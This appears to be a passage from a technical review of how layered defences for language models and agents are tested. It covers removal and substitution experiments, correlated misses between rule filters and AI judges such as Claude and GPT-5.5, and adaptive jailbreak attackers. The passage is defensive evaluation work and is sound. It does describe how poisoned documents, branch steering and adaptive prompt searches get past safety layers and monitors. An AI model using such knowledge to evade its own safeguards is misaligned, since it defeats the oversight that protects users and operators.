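Ahmed and colleagues describe the layers as "complementary rather than redundant", because 11.3 per cent of attacks get past all three, compared with 22.4 per cent for the best two. This comparison shows that the input screen stops attacks that the other two layers miss, and similar comparisons show that each of the others does too. But the layers also overlap. Either the input screen or the output audit alone would stop 9.2 per cent of attacks, all of which the context layer misses. Any one of the three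 layers would stop another 6.1 per cent.

Overall, attack success falls by 60.1 percentage points. Attacks that only one layer catches account for 46.7 of these points, or 78 per cent, and the other 13.4 come from attacks that more than one layer catches. This suggests that the layers are mostly complementary and partly redundant.

Ahmed and colleagues also claim that the layers' combined effect exceeds the sum of their individual effects, but their figures contradict this. Alone, the input screen lowers attack success by 27.2 points, the context layer by 19.6 and the output audit by 32.8. These add up to 79.6 points, but the three together achieve only 60.1. The sum is also more than the 71.4 points there were to remove, so more than one layer must be able to stop some of the attacks.

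The −2.7 means that, with the input screen on, the context layer and the output audit do slightly better together than independent layers could. They may help each other, because the context layer affects the text that the output audit reads. The input screen also passes information about suspicious inputs to the output audit, so the layers were never fully independent.

But 2.7 points is only about 8 attacks out of 284, and differences of this size may not mean much, judging by the errors on harmless questions. The full system wrongly blocks 4.8 per cent of these questions, compared with 7.4 per cent when it has only the context layer and output audit. Adding the input screen should not normally release questions that the other layers would block. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the improvement to the context layer, which removes attacks before they reach the output audit, but harmless questions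 contain no attacks to remove. The difference is about 6 questions out of 224, so a few inconsistent results could account for it.

### A layer with no effect on the attacks it was built to stop

*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) combines two defences against false documents in a question-answering system. The first trains the retriever, the component that finds relevant documents, to rank false ones lower. The second is a filter that has the model answer each question several times, leaving out a different document each time, and then discards the document whose absence most changes the answer or the model's uncertainty.

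In a test where 10 per cent of the data was poisoned, 10.1 per cent of attacks succeeded with neither defence, 7.2 per cent with only the trained retriever, and none with only the filter or with both. Removing the retriever's training from the full system therefore leaves the success rate at zero, while removing the filter raises it to 7.2 per cent and removing both raises it to 10.1 per cent. On these figures, the training is a backup against 2.9 per cent of attacks, which the filter also stops.

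Adding the training to the filter raises the share of questions for which the right document appears among the top five results from 25.9 to 31.4 per cent. An operator who judged the training only by attack success would discard it and get worse answers on ordinary questions.

It is uncertain whether the trained retriever is a backup at all. When only 5 per cent of the data was poisoned, attacks succeeded 9.1 per cent of the time against the trained retriever, compared with 6.1 per cent against the ordinary one. Kumar and colleagues ran each condition once, with 33 to 190 questions that an attacker could exploit. Zero successes in 190 would still be consistent with a true rate of about 2 per cent, and zero in 33 with a rate of almost 11 per cent, which is as high as the rate with no defence.

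The filter has the same weakness as a single-removal test. If two planted documents state the same false fact, leaving out either one changes nothing, because the other still misleads the model, so the filter discards neither. Kumar and colleagues identify this as the filter's main known weakness. They propose removing the most suspicious document and then repeating the whole comparison on the rest. They have written the code for this but have not reported results.

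### When a removal changes nothing

Removing a layer can also leave the result unchanged because the layer had nothing to act on. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) tested a memory system for AI agents that labels suspicious entries instead of deleting them. An attacker had planted false passages aimed at 100 questions. When the system ignored its labels, false passages appeared among the top five results for 94 of the questions, and the agent answered 40 per cent correctly. When the system used the labels, no false passages appeared in the top five, and the agent answered 65 per cent correctly.

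Saidi also examined two later protections. One looks for passages that seem designed to attract a particular question, and it made no further difference. The other withholds suspicious passages from the model just before it answers. Saidi reports that the experiment never tested this second protection, because the labels had already kept every false passage out of the selected results.

Entering that last result in a safety chart as a zero would be a mistake, because the withholding layer faced no attacks. Saidi could test this layer by switching off the use of labels in passage selection and leaving withholding on, provided that withholding can still identify suspicious passages. Results on the 94 questions for which false passages got through would then show whether withholding is a backup. The same applies to the other protection, although it is unclear from the published result whether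 that protection had nothing left to catch or would have missed the passages anyway.

A tester can reduce this problem by designing attacks for each component. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, did so for COBRA, a defence for agents that operate websites and software tools on a user's behalf. COBRA fixes the agent's plan before the agent sees any untrusted content. It also limits what the agent may do at each branch, because an attacker could otherwise use a misleading web page to steer the agent into a harmful branch the plan already allows.

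Zingrillo and colleagues' benchmark, STEER-Bench, has 199 attack cases in nine groups, with each group aimed at a particular component. They ran every group against the full system and again with only the target component turned off. No attack succeeded against the full system, but 55 to 100 per cent of the attacks in each group succeeded when its target component was off.

The published percentages correspond to about 174 successful attacks out of 199. The target component was necessary to stop those 174, because nothing else in COBRA did. Another component may have stopped the other 25, or they may have failed on their own.

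Fifteen of the 25 attacks belong to a group of 33 designed to make the agent accept an important value, such as a payment detail, from an untrusted source. Two simpler agents without COBRA failed against every attack in this group that Zingrillo and colleagues could run on them. That makes it more likely that another part of COBRA stopped some of the 15, but only a paired removal could identify which part.

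Each attack in STEER-Bench targets one component, so the benchmark is good at showing that the component is needed but poor at showing how much the components overlap. The AEGIS test had the same limitation because each attack matched one check. In ZTAC, by contrast, Commey ran every attack under every removal, so one attack could appear in several rows of the removal table, and another could change from "held" to "blocked" when a defence it wasn't designed to target was removed.

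The value of a layer can also depend on the model behind it. In *NRT-Bench*, the benchmark for AI operators in simulated control rooms, the same guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 percentage points on one model and raised it by 9.8 points on another. Removing them would therefore let more attacks succeed on the first model and fewer on the second. Averaging the two results with equal weight would give a reduction of about 3.5 points, which would hide both the larger benefit on the first model and the harm on the second.

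## Experiments that replace a layer's verdict instead of removing it

Removing a layer can have side effects, as when switching off ZTAC's sandbox also stopped the broker from running Python. A tester can avoid such side effects by leaving the layer in place and making it return the same verdict for every input, so that the rules around it still apply.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared the two methods on BARBICAN, a gateway that checks an AI model's calls to outside tools. They disclose that their own research group built it. The gateway has four tiers, and borderline inputs go to the most resource-intensive one, a neural classifier that labels each input malicious or benign. The gateway blocks any input that remains unresolved by default.

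The experiment ran 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, through the gateway. The unmodified gateway blocked 10,084 of the 12,500 attacks (80.7 per cent) and 520 of the 12,500 harmless prompts. The experiment then repeated the run after applying each of four operations to the classifier.

| Operation | What the tester does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Switches the classifier off | What happens without this stage? |
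| Substitution | Gives every input the same verdict | How much do the classifier's answers matter? |
| Repair | Corrects a fault in the classifier | Does the system improve when the classifier does? |
| Transplant | Puts a different, independently tested model in its place | Would a better classifier help at all? |

### Three meanings of "off"

A tester who deletes the classifier must decide what happens to the inputs it would have received. The gateway can allow them, subject to its later checks, leave them unresolved, or follow its own procedure for an unavailable classifier, which treats every borderline input as malicious.

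| Change to the classifier | Final decisions that change |
|---|---|
| Deletion, inputs allowed | 674 |
| Deletion, inputs left unresolved | 135 |
| Deletion, gateway's own procedure | 12 |
| Substitution, every verdict "malicious" | 12 |
| Substitution, every verdict "benign" | 140 |
| Repair | 55 |
| Transplant of a stronger classifier | 16 |

The largest deletion figure, 674 changes, is 56 times the smallest, 12. Of the 674 changes, 673 are attacks that newly get through, while the 12 are attacks that the classifier had let through and the gateway now blocks. Depending on what "off" means, the classifier either stops 673 attacks or does slight harm.

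Replacing a layer's verdict leaves much less to interpretation than removing the layer. Fixing the classifier's verdict to "malicious" blocks 12 more attacks, and fixing it to "benign" lets 140 more through. The verdict can therefore affect the outcome for at most 152 inputs, all of them attacks.

### Two layers behind one removal

Of the 25,000 prompts, 7,453 reached the classifier. These can be sorted, using the published results, by the classifier's verdict and by what the gateway does with them when the verdict is "benign".

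| Classifier's verdict | Blocked even if "benign" | Released if "benign" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5,971 | 140 | 6,111 |
| Benign | 1,330 | 12 | 1,342 |
| Total | 7,301 | 152 | 7,453 |

The gateway blocked all 6,111 inputs given a malicious verdict. Of the 1,342 given a benign verdict, it let 12 through and blocked the other 1,330 by default, because its release rules did not clear them.

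The 7,453 include 237 harmless prompts, which the default blocks whatever the verdict. The other 7,216 are attacks. The classifier and the default would each stop 5,747 of these on their own, only the classifier would stop 140, only the default would stop 1,317, and neither would stop 12. The two layers overlap heavily, but the default stops far more of the attacks that the classifier misses than the classifier stops of those the default misses.

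Deleting the classifier and allowing its inputs therefore removes two layers, because the default applies only to unresolved inputs and an allowed input is resolved. The 673 newly successful attacks result from removing both layers, although a table of components would list them under the classifier alone. At most 140 of them could have got through on a benign verdict if the default had stayed in place. At least 533, or 79 per cent, also depended on losing the default.

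Even then, a later check on allowed inputs blocked 6,767 of the 7,453 again. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş deleted other components, they traced most of the gateway's detections to this check, a calibration step and five handwritten rules for patterns that their own prompt generator produces. None of these steps belongs to the four documented tiers, so a safety chart with one row per tier would omit them.

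Fixing every verdict to "malicious" amounts to removing the classifier and keeping the default. On these prompts, that would stop 12 more attacks, cause no extra false alarms and cut the average time per request from 89.8 to 34.5 milliseconds. Removing the classifier and allowing its inputs would let 673 more attacks through. An operator who saw only the 673 figure might keep the classifier without realising that the default was what needed protecting.

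### Why a better classifier made no difference

In BARBICAN, a malicious verdict always blocks the input. A benign verdict releases the input only if the release rules permit it, and otherwise the default is to block. So a stage can change the outcome only for inputs that the rules allow its benign verdict to release.

Even a perfect classifier can improve on a constant verdict of "malicious" only by releasing harmless inputs. BARBICAN's classifier received 237 harmless prompts, so it could gain at most 237 correct decisions. The release rules reduced that maximum to zero, because all 152 inputs the classifier was allowed to release were attacks.

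The limit holds exactly under three assumptions. The release rules must depend only on whether the verdict is malicious or benign, not on how confident the classifier is. The classifier must not affect inputs that never reach it, and one decision must not influence later ones. BARBICAN's rule based on users' reputations breaks the last assumption, but it changed at most one decision in the runs on the classifier.

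The classifier was faulty because a wrong setting broke up its input text, turning one prompt of 29 units into 51 and inserting markers for unknown words. Across all the prompts, it scored 0.39 at separating attacks from harmless inputs, where guessing would score 0.5. Correcting the setting raised the score to 0.86, yet the gateway then stopped 41 fewer attacks. The repaired classifier gave about twice as many benign verdicts, and 93 per cent of them were wrong because almost everything reaching it was an attack.

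For the transplant, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used Prompt Guard 2, Meta's public model for detecting prompt injection. It scored 0.92 on the borderline inputs, while the original scored 0.37. It correctly identified 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway released none of them. When the researchers put the same model in the earlier stage that helps decide which inputs are borderline, 1,015 decisions changed. The share of attacks stopped rose from 80.7 to 81.3 per cent, and the false-alarm rate fell from 4.2 to 3.7 per cent.

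Switching computers unintentionally tested the same point. On the second machine, 166 of the classifier's verdicts reversed, but only 2 of the 25,000 final decisions changed.

The group's own generator produced 82 per cent of the prompts, so performance on them is a poor guide to performance elsewhere. On a separate set drawn from public collections, BARBICAN stopped only 31 per cent of attacks, while Prompt Guard 2 alone stopped 78 per cent with slightly fewer false alarms. But the limit on the classifier held on this set too. Only 44 per cent of the borderline inputs were attacks, which left many harmless ones that the transplanted model could have cleared. It correctly classified 114 of them as harmless, but the gateway still blocked them all.

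### When the verdict does matter

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated a second gateway, using recorded scores from public models, to test whether these results were specific to BARBICAN. Prompt Guard 2 allowed or blocked the clear inputs, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier also from Meta, judged the borderline ones.

This time the 3,541 borderline inputs were almost evenly split between attacks and harmless prompts. A benign verdict could release 2,009 of them, including 1,231 harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 made 972 more correct decisions than a constant "malicious" verdict and 519 more than a constant "benign" one. Substituting these constants changed 1,288 and 721 decisions respectively. Removing the classifier changed 2,253 or 1,288, depending on the meaning of "off", so a removal test would have correctly shown that the classifier mattered.

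They then moved the borderline range towards inputs that Prompt Guard 2 rated as more suspicious. Once at least 97 per cent of the borderline inputs were attacks, no classifier could have gained more than 80 correct decisions per 3,000 inputs over the better constant verdict. A strong classifier gained between 31 and 52 with its threshold adjusted for each range, but did worse than a constant verdict with its general-purpose threshold.

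A deletion test can exaggerate or understate a classifier's influence, and the error here depended mainly on the release rule. When a benign verdict could release only a tenth of the borderline inputs, deletion with inputs allowed gave more than nine times the substitution figure. When it could release all of them, deletion gave only 24 to 68 per cent of the substitution figure.

The simulation makes it more likely that the limit applies to other gateways with the same structure. It can't show how many deployed systems have that structure, and the same two researchers chose the simulation's rules.

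### Checking after every change

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turned substitution into an automated check that developers can run whenever they change the software. It compares the intact system with versions in which the classifier always returns "malicious" or always returns "benign". If the real classifier doesn't do significantly better than both, the check flags it. When at least 25 harmless inputs can be released, the check also compares the classifier with random verdicts.

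They tried it on 42 configurations of the simulated gateway that they had not used to tune it. In each one they introduced four faults, one at a time, and counted how often three kinds of check detected them.

| Fault | Substitution check | Comparison with earlier decisions | Monitoring the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's ranking reversed | 31 | 31 | 36 |
| Mostly random scores | 29 | 32 | 36 |
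| Benign verdicts can't release anything | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| Threshold set too low | 8 | 15 | 0 |

Substitution was the only method that always detected a classifier whose benign verdicts had stopped reaching the output. It was weaker at finding faults in the classifier itself. It flagged 25 of the 42 configurations before anyone introduced a fault, because their classifiers didn't beat both constant verdicts. A developer who keeps such a classifier deliberately, perhaps as a backup, has to record that decision or the check will keep failing.

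Running the check on six versions from BARBICAN's history shows how a layer can lose its influence without anyone changing it. In an early version, 18,830 prompts reached the classifier, and a benign verdict could release 3,309 harmless ones. At that time, the gateway's memory of known attacks still contained prompts copied from the test set. After the developers removed those prompts, the classifier could no longer release any harmless prompt, so its earlier value had depended on an error in another layer.

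### What published tests leave out

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences. Most had been tested by removing a layer, but none had been tested by replacing a layer's verdict with a constant one, and no evaluation gave the share of inputs reaching a later layer that were attacks. The sample didn't come from a systematic review, and the researchers classified the defences with help from a language model, whose work they checked. The counts are good evidence that these omissions are common, but not of their exact frequency.

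Only one of the 19 papers, *ADR* (2026), states where a removed layer's inputs go. It describes a detector that Uber uses to find attacks on AI agents. A cheap triage stage dismisses sessions that look harmless and sends the rest to a slower model. With triage removed, every session goes to the slower model. The share of attacks detected rises from 66.7 to 80.5 per cent, but false alarms rise from none to two and the cost per task rises by 29 per cent. Judged only by attacks detected, triage has a negative value, although its purpose is to save time and money.

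*SafeHarness* (2026), another defence in the sample, filters an agent's inputs with fixed patterns and a language model. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined its code and found that the model checks an input only after a pattern has matched. Either a pattern match or the model's verdict is enough to flag an input, so the verdict cannot add or remove a flag. The published removal test hides this redundancy because it deletes the patterns and the model together. But the model also rewrites the text that the agent receives, which may still provide protection. Measuring that protection would require running the whole system.

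Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş propose three rules for reporting such tests:

1. For each layer that receives only part of the traffic, report what share of its inputs are attacks, how many inputs its benign verdict can release, and how many of those are harmless.
2. State whether switching the layer off releases its inputs, blocks them or sends them elsewhere, and which internal states count as a block.
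3. Beside every deletion, report the results with the verdict fixed to "malicious" and then to "benign". If a stronger component exists, test that in the same position too.

The first rule would also cover an idle layer such as the one in Saidi's memory system, which received no suspicious passages to withhold. The second matters in BARBICAN, where counting the "limited allow" state as a block removes nearly all of the classifier's measured effect. The third needs only two extra runs, or three with a stronger component, so the extra work is a poor reason to skip it.

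### Finding a redundant pair

Replacing a layer's verdict avoids some side effects of removing the layer, but like removal, it doesn't show what the layer contributes when another layer catches the same inputs. Those inputs get through only when the tester sets both layers' verdicts to "benign".

The same problem limited the BARBICAN experiment. Replacing the classifier's verdict with each of two constants identified the 152 inputs whose outcome it could affect, but not whether it recognised any of the other attacks that the default blocked. The classifier's recorded verdicts showed that it and the default both caught 5,747 attacks. No published run removed only the default and left the classifier working, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the classifier would perform as a backup.

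Researchers who study neural networks face a similar choice when they copy internal values from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers two components, either of which is enough to produce the right output. Spoiling one in a working run has no effect because the other still works, but restoring either one in a failed run repairs the output, so the restoring test finds both. If the model needs both components to produce the right output, spoiling either one breaks the output, and restoring only one does not repair it.

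*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified network. The effect a component can have when restored depends on different quantities from the loss caused by removing it, and neither limits the other without further assumptions. A component can therefore look essential in one test but not in the other.

For safety layers, the equivalent of restoration is to fix every layer's verdict to "benign" and then restore the real verdicts of one layer at a time. In the 20-attack example, A would stop 12 attacks alone and B would stop 10. The intact system stops 14, so there must be 8 attacks that either layer can stop alone. This takes one run per layer plus one of the intact system. With more than two layers, the tester again needs the results for each attack to see which layers overlap.

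## Measurements of whether two layers miss the same attacks

Removal and substitution tests mostly deal with attacks that the intact system stops. Developers often estimate the share of attacks that get past every layer by multiplying the layers' miss rates. If one layer misses 13.4 per cent of attacks and another misses 10.5 per cent, the product is 1.4 per cent, or about one attack in 70.

Multiplying the miss rates assumes that the layers miss attacks independently, so that the second layer still misses only 10.5 per cent of the attacks that the first one misses. If it misses a larger share of them, more attacks get through than the product predicts. The joint-miss formula given earlier, p1·p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2)), accounts for this with the correlation ρ. If two layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks, 1 per cent get past both when ρ is zero, 3.7 per cent when ρ is 0.3, and 10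 per cent when ρ is 1.

### Why separately built layers fail together

Misses can be correlated even when two layers have nothing in common. Suppose half of all attacks are easy to spot and half are hard. Each layer misses 5 per cent of the easy attacks and 35 per cent of the hard ones, and the layers miss independently within each group. Both layers then miss 0.25 per cent of the easy attacks and 12.25 per cent of the hard ones, which averages 6.25 per cent. Each layer misses 20 per cent of attacks overall, so multiplying the overall rates would give only 4 per cent.

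*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) traces this argument to a 1985 paper on software by Eckhardt and Lee. The joint miss rate equals the product of the two layers' average miss rates plus a covariance, which measures whether the same attacks tend to be hard for both. In the example, the covariance is 2.25 percentage points.

The covariance is negative if the attacks that are hard for one layer to catch are easy for the other. Swapping the second layer's two miss rates would reduce the joint miss rate to 1.75 per cent, which is lower than it would be if the layers missed attacks independently. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that developers can in principle achieve negative covariance by forcing designs to differ.

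The classic experiment on independence used ordinary programs instead of defences. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program to the same specification, all the versions run, and the majority answer is used. The method relies on different programmers making different mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says expense held it back, since N versions cost about N times as much as one.

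Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently, using 27 versions written from one specification. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, reports that each version went through a million automated tests. The programmers came from two universities and the individual versions were extremely reliable, according to *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990). But two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99 per cent confidence level.

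They limited this conclusion to the one problem they had set. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant and colleagues examined the faults behind the joint failures and concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environments would not have prevented many of these faults.

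Language models can now write extra versions of a program with little effort. Ghanem cites two 2026 studies that repeated the experiment with coding agents and again found many joint failures. These experiments show that building two components separately is not enough to make their errors independent. However, they had no attacker, and a program's wrong answer differs from a missed attack.

### A rule layer and four AI judges

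*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measures how often defences that check an AI agent's actions before they run miss the same attacks. The test set includes 560 actions that the defences should block, such as destructive commands and attempts to expose passwords. A rule layer compares each action with 174 fixed text patterns. Four AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, each give their own verdict on the same action. Nobody adapted the actions to get past any of these layers.

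The table compares two of the possible pairs. It counts a request for human review as a catch.

| | Rules and Opus | Haiku and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 433 | 471 |
| Only the rules, or only Haiku, catch | 52 | 30 |
| Only Opus catches | 68 | 30 |
| Both miss | 7 (1.3%) | 29 (5.2%) |
| Both would miss if independent | 8 (1.4%) | 6 (1.1%) |

Haiku and Opus each miss 59 actions, or 10.5 per cent. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 6 of the same actions. They both miss 29, and the correlation between their misses is 0.43. Opus misses 49 per cent of the actions that Haiku misses, compared with 10.5 per cent of all actions.

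The rules miss 75 actions, more than Haiku does, but Opus misses only 9 per cent of those 75. The rules are therefore the better layer to pair with Opus, despite being less accurate than Haiku. A removal test would also show this, since removing the rules exposes 52 actions that Opus misses, while removing Haiku exposes 30.

### Counting equivalent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. If k independent layers each miss a share g of attacks, all of them miss a share g^k. Solving for k gives

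equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For two layers, that is the square root of the product of their miss rates.

For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 2.06. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, and ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = 1.32. Haiku and Opus together therefore stop about as many attacks as 1.3 independent judges of the same accuracy would.

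The result depends much more on the kind of layer than on which model is used. All six pairs of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.6, while all four pairs that combine the rules with a judge scored between 1.8 and 2.1. Using a judge from a different vendor helped little. Yang also tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions, and its pairs with the other judges scored between 1.26 and 1.43.

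The count measures how independent the layers are, not how many attacks they stop. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks count as two layers, but together they let a quarter of the attacks through.

The count's minimum also varies with the layers' miss rates. When one layer misses only attacks that the other also misses, the count is 1 only if the two miss rates are equal, and it rises as the gap between them grows. On one collection of actions, the rules and Sonnet scored 1.75, which seems close to 2, but the lowest possible score was 1.64 because the rules missed more than half of the collection.

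### How firm is the result for rules and judges?

The judges' individual miss rates were unstable. Sonnet missed 95 of the 560 actions in the main run and 21 when Yang repeated it with a fixed older version. In the main run, an older version of Opus that Yang had not requested answered 50 of 112 batches, and the change was usually visible only in the log of individual calls. The pattern among pairs still held in the repeat run. Counting reviews as misses, the judge pairs scored between 1.20 and 1.37 and the pairs with rules between 1.88 and 2.18.

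The evidence that the rules and the judges are independent is weaker than the evidence that the judges depend on each other. The score of 2.06 is based on only 7 joint misses, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.72 to 2.48. Yang set a formal test of independence before collecting the final verdicts, and none of the four pairs passed. Three of them could not have passed even if the layers had been exactly independent, because the data were too imprecise.

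Pooling the three collections may also hide a weak correlation between the rules' misses and the judges'. An odds ratio of 1 means two layers miss attacks independently, and a higher one means they tend to miss the same attacks. On the pooled data, the rules' odds ratios with the four judges range from 0.7 to 2.2. Comparing actions only with others from the same collection raises all four, to between 1.7 and 4.0, though none is statistically significant. The odds ratios between pairs of judges are much higher, from 7 to 43.

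Yang's own project supplied all three collections. The developers tuned the rules on one and added rules after finding failures in another. The rules miss about 6 per cent of the actions in each of those two, but 53 per cent in the third, which covers cloud services and other areas that the rules were not written for.

On 558 risky commands from an outside team, every layer missed most of the attacks. When text-pattern rules were paired with a judge, the attacks they missed were about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Adding such rules to a judge therefore does not always bring the combined miss rate close to the product of their separate miss rates.

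### Accuracy alone does not predict added value

Yang next asked how many actions an extra layer would catch that three judges had all missed. Here are the results for four layers added to the three Claude judges. A request for human review counts as a miss in the first two columns of figures and as a catch in the last two.

| Layer added | Misses alone | New catches | Misses alone, review as catch | New catches, review as catch |
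|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 28 of 32 | 13.4% | 22 of 26 |
| Rule layer with cloud rules | 11.1% | 28 of 32 | 10.0% | 22 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5 judge | 9.8% | 13 of 32 | 1.4% | 21 of 26 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 of 32 | 85.7% | 2 of 26 |

If reviews count as misses, GPT-5.5 is the most accurate of the four, but it adds fewer than half as many catches as the rules do. The Claude judges also miss most of the actions that GPT-5.5 misses.

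The cloud rules, an extra pack written for cloud services, reduce the rule layer's own miss rate by 20 per cent, from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but the combined system catches nothing new. The same was true with every other group of three judges that Yang tried. Nearly all of the pack's effect was on the cloud collection, where all four judges had already caught every extra action the pack caught.

This is the redundancy upgrade from the 20-attack example. The pack would help if the judges failed, but it adds no coverage while they work. A developer who measured only the rule layer would see a clear improvement and could easily mistake it for an improvement in the whole system.

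The blocklist shows that low accuracy doesn't make a layer valuable either. A useful addition has to catch a reasonable share of attacks and miss different ones from the existing layers. Yang tested too few additions to say how much each requirement matters, and the result for the cloud rules comes from a single pack.

### When a layer asks for human review

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 actions for human review, while the other layers each referred between 2 and 17. If a referral counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 misses 1.4 per cent of the actions and is by far the most accurate judge, but if it counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 misses 9.8 per cent, about the same as Opus.

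Yang found five conclusions that depended on whether requests for review counted as catches or misses, and GPT-5.5 looked better in all five when they counted as catches. For example, its correlations with the Claude judges were then between 0.15 and 0.25, which suggested that a judge from another vendor was fairly independent. Counting reviews as misses raised the correlations to at least 0.33. GPT-5.5 also appeared to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges missed, but it had only requested review for 8 of them.

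Counting reviews as misses instead of catches can also reverse a comparison between two whole systems. If reviews count as catches, all four judges together miss 5 actions, fewer than the 7 to 10 missed by the rules plus any one Claude judge. If reviews count as misses, the four judges miss 19 actions, and the rules plus one Claude judge miss 7 to 14.

Sending an action for review, as ZTAC's approval tier does, stops it only if the reviewer rejects it. Yang had no data on reviewers and therefore reports every result twice, once counting reviews as stops and once as misses. The figures that count reviews as misses apply to an operator with no reviewer. For an operator with one, the true result lies between the two figures and depends on how often the reviewer rejects dangerous actions.

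### Attackers who adapt

The 560 actions are fixed, but a real attacker can study a defence and try again. An attacker who found wording that no rule matches would face only the judge. If Opus performed the same on those actions as on the others, 10.5 per cent would get through instead of 1.3 per cent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attackers. They placed their seven safeguards around two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2. For each defence, an automated attacker was given the identity of the defence and ran a new search for wordings of 100 harmful requests that would get past it. They repeated the whole process three times.

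The two layers in a comparison may then face different wordings of the same request, so "missing the same attack" becomes ambiguous. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities:

| What stays the same | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The behaviour | Whether an attacker can get the same harmful request past each layer, using a different prompt for each |
| The input | Whether both layers miss the same prompt |
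| The assembled system | How often attacks on the complete system succeed |

Suppose a filter and a guard model fail on the same behaviours when attacked separately, but every prompt that gets past one would be stopped by the other. Comparing their failures by behaviour would show that they overlap, even though no single prompt gets past both. The joint-miss formula applies only to a comparison by prompt, because both layers must judge the same input. Neither comparison predicts how the assembled system will do, because one layer can change what the next receives and the attacker has to get past all of them with one prompt.

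### The correlation with no defence at all

For the first quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed began by attacking Vicuna three times with every safeguard off. The requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the others, with an average correlation of 0.620. No layer was present, so this correlation came from the requests, the attacker and the grading of the answers.

Two layers therefore need a correlation well above 0.620 before it suggests that they share a weakness. The 15 pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest was only 0.026 above the baseline, while the three estimates behind the baseline themselves ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Without the baseline, a reader could have taken any of these correlations for strong evidence of a shared blind spot. (The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations near zero, but mainly because it blocked almost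 everything.)

Testing layers on the same inputs can also mislead. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 adversarial prompts through every layer, and two of the layers, the filter for improbable text and a probe that reads the model's early internal activity, had a correlation of exactly 1. Neither had blocked a single prompt, so both passed on whatever the model answered. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always running the undefended model on the same prompts, because the comparison shows when a layer is doing nothing.

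The method also works poorly on strong defences, because a layer that misses almost no attacks gives a tester very few misses to compare. Llama 2 resisted so many of the attacks that the three baseline estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too wide a range to compare any pair against.

### A different attacker changes the result

The guard model seemed to be the only strong layer around Vicuna when Alotaibi and Ahmed tested it with an attacker that recombined stock sentences. It cut that attacker's success rate from 74 per cent with no defence to 3 per cent. A second attacker, a language model that rewrote the request itself, succeeded against the guard 19 per cent of the time.

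The second attacker tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first, so greater effort can't explain its success. It was also much weaker in general, succeeding only 22 per cent of the time with no defence. It succeeded nearly as often with the guard on, but the two rates come from separate searches, so they don't show exactly how much the guard stopped.

An estimate of joint misses depends on the attacker as much as the individual miss rates behind it do. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that such an estimate describes a combination of defences, attacker and protected model, and means little unless all three are specified.

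### Predicting the assembled system

Because the guard stopped almost everything the first attacker tried, Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six layers without it. For 47.3 per cent of the requests, separate attacks on each of the six had all succeeded, which gives a predicted success rate for attacks on the six together. The actual rate was 57.3 per cent.

Multiplying the six separate success rates gives a prediction of about 14 per cent. That is too low partly because Vicuna refuses some requests even with no defence, and multiplying counts those refusals six times. The 47.3 per cent already allows for the overlap between layers, but it was still too low. The best single layer let through 64.7 per cent, so adding the other five achieved less than half of the improvement predicted from the separate tests.

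Four pairs of layers also each let through more attacks than predicted, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone. On Llama 2, the six layers let through 6.3 per cent of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3 per cent. The seven layers around Vicuna, including the guard, let through 2.3 per cent and the guard alone let through 3 per cent, a difference too small to interpret.

A similar gap appeared with harmless requests. Tested one at a time, the seven layers led to at least one refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. With all seven layers in place, the system refused 83, including 23 that it had answered with each layer alone. Combining layers can therefore cause failures that do not appear when each layer is tested separately.

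Alotaibi and Ahmed note that other researchers have designed successful attacks against whole pipelines of safeguards. The only one of their three measurements that covers such attacks is testing the finished system against an attacker who can adapt to it.

### Shared mechanism or hard cases

Both studies find that AI-based layers tend to fail on the same cases, and both advise developers to test the assembled system. Neither study can determine how much of the correlation comes from a weakness the layers share and how much from cases that would be hard for any layer.

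If two judges miss the same attacks because they were trained similarly, replacing one with a differently trained judge should help. If they miss them because the attacks are hard to recognise from the text, a new judge will probably miss them too, and the developer needs a layer that uses information other than the text.

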